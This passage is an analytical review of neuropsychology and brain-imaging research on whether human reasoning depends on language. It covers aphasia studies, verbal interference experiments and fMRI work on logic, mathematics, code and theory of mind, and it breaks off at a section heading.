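Their first study used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the patient matches cards to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner doesn't tell him which rule to use, only whether each match is correct. After a while the examiner changes the rule without warning, so the patient has to notice that his method has stopped working and find another.

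In 2005, Baldo and colleagues gave this test to 41 patients with strokes on either side of the brain. Patients with more severe aphasia had more trouble switching rules, and comprehension predicted performance better than any other language ability. Language scores did not predict performance on Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured cubes, so the aphasic patients were not simply worse at everything.

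The 2015 paper repeated the study with 81 patients who all had left-sided strokes. The 46 with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the six rules, compared with 4.4 for the other 35. Of the people with aphasia, the seven with the worst comprehension all failed to get past the first rule. Five of them had Wernicke's aphasia and two had transcortical sensory aphasia, in which people understand poorly but can repeat what they hear.

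Baldo and colleagues argue that these patients understood the task, since all but one person in the study managed at least one rule. That is reasonable evidence that they knew they had to match cards, but weaker evidence that they were using the examiner's feedback, because the first rule is colour and a patient who liked to match colours would get it right anyway.

Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices allow a finer comparison because their 36 problems require different skills. Some look like wallpaper with a piece missing, and a person can solve them by finding the piece that looks right. Others require relational reasoning, or combining two or more changes. For example, if shapes grow larger from left to right and turn from white to black from top to bottom, the missing shape must be both large and black. *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?* (Baldo, Bunge and colleagues, 2010)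 classed 17 of the problems as visual matching and 10 as relational, then compared 78 aphasic patients with 29 who had left-sided strokes but normal language scores.

Both groups did well on visual matching. On the relational problems, the aphasic patients got 44.1% right and the others 73.1%; guessing would give about 17%. The relational problems were harder for everyone, and a hard test often separates two groups more than an easy one does. Baldo and colleagues concede that they could not make the two tasks equally difficult. When they repeated the analysis using only patients who had done less well on visual matching, the aphasic patients' scores still dropped more on the relational problems.

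### Arranging pictures

For the other new study in the 2015 paper, Baldo and colleagues used two tests from the Wechsler intelligence scale. One was Picture Arrangement, the story-ordering test on which S.A. had reached the 84th percentile. In the other, Picture Completion, the patient points to whatever is missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. Both require good eyesight and attention, but arranging a story takes more reasoning. The researchers also looked at a face-matching test, which requires hardly any reasoning.

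The sample was 60 people who had had a single left-sided stroke, 37 of whom had aphasia. Of those 37, seventeen had anomic aphasia, nine had Broca's, five had conduction aphasia, five had Wernicke's, and one fitted no type. None had global aphasia. The study can therefore show how reasoning varies in mostly mild or moderate aphasia, but it provides little evidence about people who have lost nearly all language.

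| Test | Aphasic patients | Patients without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting, rules found out of 6 (2015) | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Raven's, visual matching (2010) | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Raven's, relational reasoning (2010) | 44.1% | 73.1% |
| Picture Arrangement (2015) | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Picture Completion (2015) | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Face matching (2015) | 81% | 84% |

The aphasic patients also had about a year less schooling, and their strokes had destroyed 136 cubic centimetres of brain on average, against 32 in the other group. Baldo and colleagues treated age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage as covariates, to estimate how much the groups would differ if they were alike in these respects. After this adjustment, the difference in Picture Arrangement remained significant, but the difference in Picture Completion did not.

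A significant result on one test and a non-significant one on another can come from two effects of nearly the same size, so this pattern does not show that aphasia impairs reasoning and spares other abilities. The gap was 26 percentage points for Picture Arrangement and 19.5 for Picture Completion, but scores on Picture Completion were also less spread out, so the two unadjusted gaps are almost equal, at about 1.2 and 1.1 standard deviations. Showing that aphasia affected performance on one test more than the other would require testing the difference between the gaps. The researchers did this for the matrices in 2010 but report no such test here. Judged by the published norms for each age, five of the 37 aphasic patients were significantly impaired on Picture Arrangement and seven on Picture Completion, which if anything suggests a larger effect on Picture Completion.

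Comprehension was also only weakly related to Picture Arrangement. After the same adjustments, the correlation was 0.27, so comprehension could account for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Two patients who understood equally well could therefore arrange pictures very differently. For card sorting the correlation was 0.46, or about 21% of the variation, which is stronger evidence of a link. The evidence that reasoning is linked to language is thus fairly good for card sorting and relational matrices, but poor for Picture Arrangement.

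### Damage to neighbouring areas

Even a strong correlation would not show whether these patients reason badly because they lost language or because the stroke also destroyed neighbouring tissue. This is Kean and colleagues' main reply to the group studies, and Basso and De Renzi made a similar suggestion in 1973.

Adjusting for the size of the damage does not answer them, because it ignores the location. It treats a patient who has lost 60 cubic centimetres of temporal lobe the same as one who has lost 60 cubic centimetres of frontal lobe, though perhaps only the first has lost tissue that matters for the matrices. The adjustment is also unreliable when one group has more than four times as much damage as the other, because few patients in the two groups have damage of similar size.

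The researchers in the 2010 study did look at where the damage was. They divided the brain into small cubes and tested whether patients with damage in each cube scored worse than patients without it. Failures on the relational problems were associated with damage to the middle and upper left temporal lobe, which is important for language, and to part of the lower parietal lobe. Failures on visual matching were associated with damage further back, in areas that process what people see. This makes it less likely that the relational problems were merely harder, since difficulty alone would not explain why the two kinds of problem depended on different tissue.

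But the map would show damage in roughly the same place in patients who reasoned badly if relational reasoning had its own tissue within or beside the language areas. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this among the limits of their study.

The objection does not apply to one of their cases, Chelsea, a deaf woman who first received hearing aids and language lessons at 32 and had normal brain scans. She scored in the average range or above at Picture Completion, Block Design and jigsaw puzzles, but did badly at Picture Arrangement every time she took it. On Raven's matrices she solved all the visual-matching problems but only 20% of the relational ones. Her parents, who had left school after six and nine years, scored normally on a harder version.

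Chelsea's scores look very similar to those of the aphasic group, and a stroke cannot explain them. But the two sets of scores may have different causes. Chelsea had no formal education before she was 32, and schooling may matter more for arranging a comic strip than for doing a jigsaw. She also grew up without language, so she may have missed the help it gives in learning to reason, which adults with aphasia had before they lost language.

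### Abstract categories and other people's beliefs

Language might be especially helpful for thinking about abstract categories such as democracy, whose instances don't share a look the way lemons do. To test this, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues devised nonverbal problems about the meanings of things (*Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language*, 2021). They rated a problem as more abstract the more it required people to disregard both how things look and where they usually occur together. People can match a lemon with a tennis ball by sight alone, and a spoon with a bowl just by knowing that both are found in kitchens. To match a thermometer with a clock, they have to think of both as measuring something.

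People with aphasia were less accurate and slower overall than healthy people. Langland-Hassan and colleagues emphasise that the difference in speed grew as the problems became more abstract. Among people with aphasia, those who spoke less well also took longer to report how confident they were in an answer. The researchers see these results as some support for the view that language aids abstract thought and people's ability to judge their own thinking.

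This fits the idea that language helps but isn't required, since the patients could still answer, though slowly. But general slowness could produce a similar pattern. If a healthy person takes four seconds over a concrete problem and six over an abstract one, a patient who does everything at half speed will take eight and twelve. Abstraction then adds four seconds instead of two, even though he has no particular trouble with it.

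A study of theory of mind found a much larger deficit. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Greek speakers with a degenerative disease that gradually destroys grammar. The participants watched short silent videos and judged whether the ending fitted the story. In some videos, something changes while the main character is not looking, so the viewer has to keep track of his false belief. In others, the ending depends only on physical causes.

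The patients got 86% right on the physical videos, and 20 healthy people got 88%. On the videos about false beliefs, the healthy people again got 88%, but the patients got 54%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The patients understood how the task worked, or they would have failed on the physical videos too.

Peristeri and colleagues also had the patients repeat sentences. Those who were better at repeating complement clauses, as in "The nurses said that the doctor's flight is delayed", did better on false-belief tasks. Their ability to repeat other complex sentences of the same length did not reliably predict how well they did on these tasks. This finding is more specific than most in this literature, and it is what we would expect if people use complement clauses to represent beliefs.

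But the patients also did badly at remembering which digit had appeared two places back, and at shifting attention from a large shape to the small shapes that composed it. These two abilities alone accounted for 64% of the variation in their false-belief scores. Performance on complement clauses alone accounted for 72%, and all the measures together for 83%. Complement clauses therefore added only 19 percentage points to what memory and attention explained.

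Peristeri and colleagues interpret the overlap to mean that grammar affects theory of mind largely through memory and attention. But a disease that is gradually destroying all these abilities would produce the same overlap even if none of them affected any other, because patients who have had it longer, or whose disease progresses faster, will tend to be worse at everything. The analysis is also based on 14 people whose scores on complement clauses all fell between 4 and 10 out of 33, so a point or two could matter a good deal. And PH, whose brain damage was not progressive, had severe difficulty with complement clauses yet did almost perfectly on false-belief tasks, so losing these clauses is probably not enough to cause the failure.

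### Which patients are the right test

Baldo and colleagues think the single-case studies used the wrong patients. They define severe aphasia as being unable to produce meaningful language, failing to match single words to pictures and having difficulty with simple sentences. S.A. and PH were mainly agrammatic. S.A. still recognised most words, and such patients may also have kept much of their inner speech. Baldo and colleagues report that their own agrammatic patients did fairly well at card sorting and Picture Arrangement, except those who also had serious trouble understanding language. They therefore agree that people can reason without grammar. They think "core language", the ability to formulate and understand something meaningful, is what matters for reasoning, and that people with lasting Wernicke's aphasia are the best test of this.

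Baldo and colleagues searched their data for exceptions, people with severely impaired comprehension who could still reason. They found none in card sorting. In Picture Arrangement, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70%, above the 60.8% average for their patients without aphasia, though they do not count this as an exception.

Baldo and colleagues' criticism of the single cases is partly right. A patient who has lost his grammar but kept thousands of words does not refute the view that people reason by talking to themselves in words. S.A.'s score on Picture Arrangement is a counterexample to the view that putting a story in order requires grammar, but Baldo and colleagues do not hold that view.

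Some of their own results do not fit this distinction, however. In the 2010 study, patients with Broca's aphasia, many of whom are agrammatic, did well on visual matching but much worse on the relational problems. The paper lists them with the Wernicke's and global patients as the groups that came closest to guessing. Chelsea's case is also hard to fit. She had learned many English words but very little grammar, and said things like "They are buy the grapes". If reasoning needs words rather than grammar, she should have done better, unless the lessons came too late.

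Baldo and colleagues also admit that they are speculating when they assume that inner speech is disordered in Wernicke's aphasia and relatively intact in patients whose main difficulty is getting words out. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, asked patients to judge silently whether two words rhymed. Even patients who could name objects aloud and tell when spoken words rhymed were severely impaired at this silent task. Rhyming tests only the sounds of inner speech, but the result shows that one cannot infer the state of a person's inner speech from how well they talk.

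Kean and colleagues also want patients with a profound loss of language, because patients with milder losses might be reasoning with the surviving language tissue. Both groups agree that leftover language could help patients reason, but they disagree about which part of it would help, and so about which patients have lost enough language.

People with Wernicke's aphasia often do not notice their own mistakes, which is a serious handicap in a card-sorting test that consists largely of noticing them. The patients who understand least would provide the best test of Baldo and colleagues' theory, but they are also the hardest to test fairly, because it is difficult to know whether they have grasped the task. Baldo and colleagues say they could not have explained a theory-of-mind task to their most impaired patients.

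### Global aphasia before and after training

In a treatment study, *Evaluating the effect of a non-linguistic cognitive intervention on functional communication*, Adjei-Nicol, Sacchett and Beeke (2025) worked with six people in Britain who had global aphasia. The researchers first gave them a short version of the card-sorting test, but none of the six could understand what it required.

The researchers then trained them in attention, perception and the meanings of things, using only gestures and ten simple words and phrases such as "look" and "your turn". The 16 tasks began with following a target across a screen and went on to matching gestures with pictures and sorting pictures into categories. Most of the six took between five and 15 sessions. The goal was for them to need less help communicating, and four of them needed significantly less afterwards, according to relatives or others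 who knew them. The researchers also gave them Raven's matrices and a test of spoken comprehension before and after the training.

| Patient | Raven's before (of 36) | Raven's after | Comprehension before (of 40) | Comprehension after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard | 4 | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| Peter | 3 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Alan | 27 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| Ruby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Henry | 20 | 31 | 10 | 10 |
| Kevin | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

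On the matrices, four of the patients at first scored below chance, and Ruby scored zero, so some of them were probably not choosing among the answers at all. Such scores are very weak evidence of how well a patient reasons. But a large study that averaged them with the rest would count these patients as having both very severe aphasia and very poor reasoning, which would raise the correlation between the two.

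Henry, one of the six, raised his score on the matrices from 20 to 31 while his comprehension did not change. If his first score had been low because he lacked language, it should have stayed low. Only 10 of the 36 problems are relational by the 2010 classification, so he must have solved at least five of those to get 31 right. Aphasic patients in 2010 solved an average of 44.1% of the relational problems, and most of them had far milder aphasia than Henry.

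His improvement could have come from practice, since he had seen the test before, and Adjei-Nicol and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. But a practice effect would weaken the language explanation just as much, because it too would mean that his first score understated what he could do without language. The study does not show that such underestimates are common. Ruby still scored zero on the matrices afterwards, though she got better at matching objects with pictures and at sorting pictures into categories. The researchers believe all six had severe cognitive deficits along with their aphasia.

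### Keeping healthy people's words busy

Researchers can also study the question in healthy people, using verbal-interference experiments. Participants solve problems while they say something irrelevant, such as "na na na", or repeat speech they hear through headphones, which is supposed to occupy their inner speech. If they do worse than people who tap a rhythm instead, the experimenters infer that they normally use inner speech for the problems.

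In 2005, Baldo and colleagues found that saying "na na na" made healthy people worse at card sorting. In another experiment they cite, repeating speech disrupted people's reasoning about beliefs but tapping did not. In a third experiment, which also used a nonverbal task about beliefs, people who were repeating speech did worse than usual but still better than chance. These results have an advantage over correlations in patients because the experimenter creates the interference and no stroke has damaged nearby brain tissue.

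The conclusion then depends on the comparison with tapping. Suppose people sort 90% of cards correctly in silence, 88% while tapping and 75% while saying "na na na". They may have needed their inner speech, or talking may simply be more distracting than tapping. According to Kean and colleagues, the nonverbal task must be as hard as the verbal one when people do each alone, and the verbal task must then interfere reliably more. Experimenters should also show that the nonverbal task can disrupt something, such as remembering where objects were, because otherwise it may be too easy to disrupt anything. Kean and colleagues say many studies fall short of this.

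They add that repeating syllables occupies the brain areas for articulating and hearing speech, not those for words and grammar. This is a good reason to doubt that such experiments show people thinking in sentences. Keeping the mouth busy is enough to stop someone from rehearsing words, so the objection is weaker against Baldo and colleagues, who suggest that silent rehearsal helps people keep track of a problem.

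But rehearsal does not explain the patients' results very well. The two people with transcortical sensory aphasia could repeat words, so they should have been able to rehearse them, yet they were among the worst at card sorting. Baldo and colleagues conclude that meaningful language matters more than repetition. They may be right, but saying "na na na" leaves a healthy person's understanding of language intact, so the experiments with healthy people and the results from patients seem to point to different ways in which language might help.

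Comparing cultures could help show whether losing inner speech causes the loss of reasoning. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which talking through nonverbal problems helped European Americans but could hinder East Asian Americans. They infer that East Asian patients with aphasia should not show the same loss of reasoning as their patients in California, and in 2015 they were testing this with colleagues in Taiwan. If damage to neighbouring tissue is the cause instead, patients in Taiwan should reason as badly as those in California.

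## Scanning the brain's language areas during thought, 2009 to 2024

If people reason by silently talking to themselves, a healthy person's language areas should be active during reasoning. Those areas should show little activity if strokes destroy language and reasoning together only because the tissue for each is close together. Researchers can test this with functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Scanning healthy people also removes doubt about whether they understood the task.

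### Finding one person's language areas

The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person, so researchers first have to find them in each participant. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues do this with a short preliminary test called a localizer. The participant reads sentences one word at a time, and in other stretches reads strings of nonwords such as "u blunker o stowlaf". Both tasks require her to look at letters and pay attention, and she can pronounce both kinds of text. But only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so a spot that responds more to them probably processes meaning or grammar, not just print.

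The scanner divides the brain into voxels, which are blocks a few millimetres across. Researchers look within the broad zones where most people have language areas and keep the voxels that most clearly respond more to sentences than to the comparison condition. Then they measure those voxels again in new data, because random noise will make some voxels appear to show this difference. Suppose a zone has 1,000 voxels, none of them involved in language. The 100 with the largest apparent difference would still show it in the data used to pick them. In a new scan the noise would be different, so only a real difference would remain.

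The researchers then look at how the same voxels respond when the participant adds numbers or watches a film. They usually measure how much more the voxels respond to one task than to another.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, summarise two decades of scanning research on the brain's language areas. These areas lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active both when people understand language and when they produce it. They respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to those lists than to nonwords, so they seem to handle both sentence structure and word meanings. This matters because theories that people think in language usually say that they think with one or the other.

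### Why an average brain can mislead

Older studies usually lined up everyone's brain scans and averaged them. Ten people might each have one patch of tissue for language and, right next to it, another for arithmetic. Because brains differ, the same point on the map could fall in the language patch of five people and the arithmetic patch of the other five. On average, that point would respond to both sentences and sums at half strength. It would look like a single area that does both, although nobody in the group has such an area.

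Some researchers thought that Broca's area, the part of the left frontal lobe that Broca linked to speech, was specialised for language. Others thought that it helped with difficult tasks of every kind. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned 40 adults and found both kinds of tissue there. In each person, a patch that responded more to sentences than to nonwords was surrounded by patches that responded more to nonwords. The participants had to remember what they read, and the surrounding patches responded to the extra effort of remembering nonwords.

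This result supports Basso and De Renzi's 1973 explanation of why aphasic patients often reason badly, since an injury to Broca's area will usually damage both kinds of tissue. The problem is probably worse in severe aphasia. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson note that small injuries to the language network do not cause severe or lasting deficits, so a patient who has permanently lost language has usually lost a lot of brain tissue.

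### Arithmetic, memory and self-control

Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (*Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, 2011) used the localizer to test whether language areas also respond to other demanding tasks. These included arithmetic, holding things in memory, and the Stroop test, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. According to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, only one language area, in the left middle frontal gyrus, responded to such tasks.

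The figures below come from the 2012 study of Broca's area, which used some of the same data. Between 13 and 16 people did an easy and a hard version of each task. The figures show how much more each patch responded to the hard version, as a percentage change in the signal. Each kind of patch has two columns, one for the front of Broca's area (area 45) and one for the back (area 44).

| Comparison | Language, front | Language, back | General, front | General, back |
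|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus nonwords | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Adding larger minus smaller numbers | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Remembering more minus fewer locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering more minus fewer digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Stroop, hard minus easy | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Harder sums clearly changed activity in the tissue around the two language patches, but not in the patches themselves. That tissue belongs to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to almost any difficult task, whether it involves numbers, locations or words.

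The results for the back language area are less clear. It responded to extra digits and to the Stroop test nearly as strongly as it did to sentences. The signal may have leaked from neighbouring general-purpose tissue, but harder sums should then have raised the response too, and they did not. Alternatively, people may silently repeat the digits and be unable to avoid reading the colour words. If so, the result modestly supports Baldo and colleagues' suggestion that language helps people keep track of a problem by letting them rehearse it.

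The zeros for addition are also imprecise. In the front patch, the statistical uncertainty allows a true difference of about 0.18, half the response to sentences. Data from thirteen people are enough to show that arithmetic does not activate this patch as strongly as sentences do, but not to rule out a weaker response. The case for separation therefore depends on whether other tasks and other laboratories produce the same result.

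### Logic, algebra and advanced mathematics

Logic is a hard case because people usually state arguments in words. *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference* (Monti, Parsons and Osherson, 2009) compared two kinds of inference. One depended on words such as "not", "or" and "if … then", as in "If the lamp is lit then the door is open; the lamp is lit; so the door is open." The other depended on grammar, such as working out that "Ann gave Bill the book" means the same as "Bill was given the book by Ann". Participants also judged whether similar sentences were grammatical, so the researchers could subtract the brain activity due to reading them.

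After the subtraction, only the grammatical inferences activated the usual language areas. The logical ones activated a different set, which Monti and colleagues regard as the core of deduction. Both kinds also activated frontal and parietal areas that seem to give general support. But judging whether a sentence is grammatical already uses the language areas heavily, so the subtraction shows only that drawing a logical conclusion requires little more of them than reading does. The language areas may still have been active while people thought about the argument. Kean and colleagues later tested logic with the localizer.

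Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012), in *Thought Beyond Language*, did something similar for algebra, which needs no words. Monti Lab's *Fighting the fight* explains the idea with two pairs. "The girl kissed the boy" describes the same event as "The boy was kissed by the girl", and 5 − 3 = 2 states the same fact as 5 = 3 + 2. In both cases a person has to recognize that the relation is the same although the order has changed. The sentences activated language areas, while the equations activated parietal areas on both sides of the brain that other studies had linked to judging quantities. If one mechanism handled all structure, the two tasks should have activated the same areas. The results agree well with the case of S.A., who could handle reversed subtractions but not reversible sentences.

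Simple equations may not need language because adults have practised them so often. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene therefore studied professional mathematicians, who work with ideas that nobody could learn by counting objects. Dehaene (2017) described the main task in a lecture at the Collège de France. Fifteen mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences judged quickly and intuitively whether advanced statements, some mathematical and some not, were true.

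The mathematical statements activated a consistent set of areas only in the mathematicians. These were frontal, parietal and lower temporal areas on both sides, and they were much the same for algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, report that these areas did not overlap with the classical language areas on the left. The mathematicians must have used language to take in the statements, since they were in sentences, but they apparently did not need it to decide whether a statement about topology was true once they had understood it.

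### Computer code

Programming languages resemble English more than equations do. They have words, a strict grammar and nested phrases, and people write code partly for other people to read. If the language areas handled structured symbols in general, they should respond to code.

In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults who knew Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures to make a cartoon character move. The participants read a short program and predicted what it would do. They also read problems that described the same operations in English, which let the researchers separate reading code from thinking through the problem.

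| Difference in response | Multiple demand network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Python minus nonwords | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Python minus the same kind of problem in English | 1.03 | −0.98 |
| ScratchJr minus nonwords | 1.23 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| ScratchJr minus the same kind of problem in English | 1.38 | −0.99 |

The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code in both programming languages than to the same kind of problem in English, while the language network responded more strongly to the English problems. The language network's response to ScratchJr was hardly different from its response to nonwords, so an adult can evidently understand a simple program without that network.

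The language areas did respond to Python, however. Measured from the response to nonwords, the response to Python was about 44% as large as the response to the English problems. To test whether English words in the code were responsible, the researchers had replaced the names in half the programs with Japanese ones. The response stayed the same even in people who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues also doubt that the participants were silently naming the symbols, because the pictures in ScratchJr would have been just as easy to name. They think the language areas were most likely responding to something in the problems themselves, which included manipulating strings of letters as well as doing sums, but they do not know what. The response to Python is a problem for the claim that these areas respond only to language.

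A second group reached much the same conclusion about where the brain processes code. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, 15 programmers with at least five years' experience read Python in the scanner. The areas they used overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser extent, mathematics, but differed from the language network.

### Other people's minds

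Theory of mind is a harder test, because people talk about beliefs constantly and earlier studies had found overlap with the language areas. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*, used data from 151 people, a far larger sample than in the studies of mathematics or code. Participants read short stories about false beliefs and false photographs. A false photograph is one that is out of date, such as a picture of an apple that someone has since eaten. Both kinds of story require the reader to distinguish an outdated view of the world from the facts, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

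All the core language areas responded more to the stories about beliefs. Language areas also respond more when words are harder to predict from what came before and when related words are further apart in a sentence, and the two sets of stories differed in both ways. When Shain and colleagues allowed for these differences, the effect shrank by 84%, so it is weak evidence that language areas help people reason about minds.

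The participants also watched a short video that told its story without words. Their language areas responded no more to scenes that made viewers think about a character's beliefs than to other scenes. If these areas handled reasoning about beliefs, they should have responded more to those scenes, so the remaining 16% more likely comes from a leftover difference between the stories than from theory of mind.

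The areas that do respond to beliefs form the theory-of-mind network, which is separate from both the language network and the multiple demand network. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* describes 43 people who listened to stories and watched silent films. The theory-of-mind network closely followed material that conveyed a lot about what characters thought and wanted, with or without words, but followed an informational text only weakly. The language and theory-of-mind networks probably still exchange information, since a listener often has to work out what a speaker has in mind. Shain and colleagues point out that these two networks rise and fall in activity together more than either does with the multiple demand network.

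### The case that language is for communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed these results in *Nature* in 2024. They write that the language areas are "largely 'silent'" during every kind of thought tested so far, and that patients with severe aphasia show that none of these kinds of thought requires language. They add that good language doesn't guarantee good thinking. Some people with intellectual disabilities, such as those with Williams syndrome, build sentences and understand words nearly as well as anyone, and other people reason poorly after a brain injury that leaves their language intact. Together with the aphasic patients, these cases form a double dissociation, meaning that either language or thinking can be impaired while the other is largely spared.

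Fedorenko and colleagues put some of this too strongly. The word "largely" has to allow for the language network's response to Python code. Their list of tasks during which the network is silent includes judging events, but Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues reported in 2021 that it is "recruited" for that. Fedorenko and colleagues also call the evidence from patients "unequivocal". That word fits the claim that some adults reason well with very little language better than the claim that they lose nothing else when they lose language.

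The argument so far is about what the brain uses when people think. The paper's title makes a claim about the function of language, and showing that the language network is inactive during thought does not establish that claim. The liver isn't involved in arithmetic either, but that doesn't show that it is for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore add separate evidence that languages have the features one would want in a code for sending messages.

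Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Languages also keep related words close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13 in English order. Few languages mix the word-order patterns of English and Japanese, and orders that do so bring the total to 20 or 22. Greater distances make a sentence harder to produce and understand, so the common orders help both speakers and listeners.

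The two sides disagree most directly about ambiguity. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that a system designed for communication would not have so many words with several meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity makes communication more efficient. A listener can usually tell from context which meaning of "bank" a speaker intends, so a language can reuse a short word instead of inventing a longer one. They add that if we thought in English, our thoughts would be ambiguous too, and they do not seem to be. A person who thinks "I must go to the bank" knows whether she means the side of a river or the place where she keeps her money.

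The last point is a good argument against the idea that a thought is nothing more than a sentence. It is a weaker argument against the idea that people use sentences as an aid to thought, because someone who talks to herself already knows the context and can understand ambiguous words as well as any listener can. Short words and short distances would also help anybody whose memory is limited, with or without an audience. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that communication is not the only possible explanation for some of these features. They also say that the two functions do not exclude each other, and that they are not making strong claims about why language evolved. Their remaining claim is about which use has done more to shape the languages people speak now, and brain scans can do little to settle it.

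### Watumull's rejoinder

Jeffrey Watumull, who works in Chomsky's linguistic tradition, rejects the question of what language is for. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), he compares language to art and mathematics, which have many uses but don't exist for any of them. By language he means an internal capacity to combine two items into a unit, combine that unit with something else, and so on without limit. He thinks people use it mainly to talk to themselves, and that doing so creates their thoughts instead of reporting thoughts they already had. In support, he cites the experience of not knowing what you think until you hear what you say.

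He accuses Fedorenko and colleagues of failing to define language, thought or communication. This is not quite fair, since they describe language as whatever enables us to produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world together with the ability to reason over it. These definitions are rough, but good enough for us to tell which results would count against the theory.

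The underlying disagreement is about what should count as language. If Watumull means an abstract ability to combine things, S.A. may well still have had it, since he could do sums with brackets. But calling this thinking in language would stretch the word to cover Fodor's language of thought, which nobody speaks. If Watumull means the capacity people use to form English sentences, his view has a problem, because S.A. reasoned about causes and beliefs without being able to form such sentences.

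Most people have found that hearing themselves say something sometimes makes a vague idea clear. Brain scans don't contradict this, but the experience supports only the view that language helps with some thoughts.

Watumull also doubts that anyone can infer the purpose of language from patterns of brain activity, which he describes as diffuse and only imperfectly related to the use of language. He is right about purpose, for the reason already given. But if an area is no more active during a task than during the reading of nonsense, that is still evidence that the task makes little use of that area.

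His remark about diffuse activity points to a more practical objection. Conversation uses far more of the brain than the core language network, including matching areas in the right hemisphere and areas that plan the movements of speech. If "language" means all of this, researchers who examine only a few areas in the left hemisphere might miss the ones that help people think.

Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the core network is the right place to look because it processes both word meanings and sentence structure. By contrast, the areas that plan speech or recognise its sounds are not sensitive to meaning. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, add that the core areas are closely connected and that language causally depends on them. Researchers have also looked outside the core network. Shain and colleagues examined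 its right-hemisphere counterparts and the angular gyri, and found that they responded to social scenes, but no more strongly to beliefs than to other social content. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues searched the whole brain for areas that responded more strongly to Python problems than to English ones. Every area they found also responded when people remembered locations, which requires no words.

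This is convincing evidence against the view that people reason in meaningful sentences, since the core network is active when people produce sentences as well as when they hear them. It is less convincing against the view that people merely repeat sounds to themselves, as with a telephone number, because the network by definition excludes the areas for speech sounds.

### What a scan can't show

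A response in the language areas shows at most that people use language for a task. Studies of patients are needed to show whether the task requires it. A missing response is more informative, if the scan was sensitive enough to detect one.

Scans may not be sensitive enough to detect language use that helps only briefly. Blood flow takes several seconds to rise and fall, and in the 2012 study the scanner recorded one image of the brain every two seconds. Suppose someone spends ten seconds on a problem, including half a second naming a rule she has just noticed. Her language areas would be at work for only 5% of the time, and an average over time could easily hide this, yet the name might have enabled her to remember the rule. An average across a group could also hide a minority who talk themselves through such problems.

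The most important gap in these studies is learning, because the participants were adults who already knew how to add, program or prove theorems. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues accept that language may help people learn to program even if they don't need it afterwards, and the same could be true of logic or of reasoning about beliefs. Mathematicians have certainly learned most of their subject through language, from teachers and books, though they may not think in language when they use it later.

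On a stronger theory, children first reason in language and later manage without it. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt this, partly because the language network is already distinct from the areas for reasoning in children of about four. Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain* reports a study in which the areas for language and for theory of mind were separate in children as young as three. Fedorenko and colleagues also point to deaf children who spend years with little access to any language. These children can still learn mathematics and work out causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

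But a three-year-old has already been talking for a year or more, so these scans cannot show what she relied on when she began. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question what the future language areas do before a child has any language. They would most like to observe the changes between six months and three years of age, when children start to connect words with meanings but are very hard to scan.

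## Studies that joined scans with patients, 2021 and 2026

Scans of healthy people show which brain areas they use for a task, and studying patients with damage to those areas can show whether the task requires them. Each method can help fill a gap left by the other. *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Hope Kean as saying that either method alone leaves room for alternative explanations.

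Scanning healthy people and testing patients with aphasia work best together when both groups do the same task. If the language areas are active and patients who have lost them fail, language probably matters for the task. If the areas are active but the patients succeed, healthy people may be using language areas they don't need for the task. If the areas are inactive and some patients fail, damage to neighbouring tissue is the more likely cause. If the areas are inactive and the patients succeed, adults probably neither use language for the task nor need it. Researchers had rarely been able to make these comparisons because, as Ivanova and colleagues observed in 2021, scanning studies and studies of aphasia usually used different tasks.

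### Is this event plausible?

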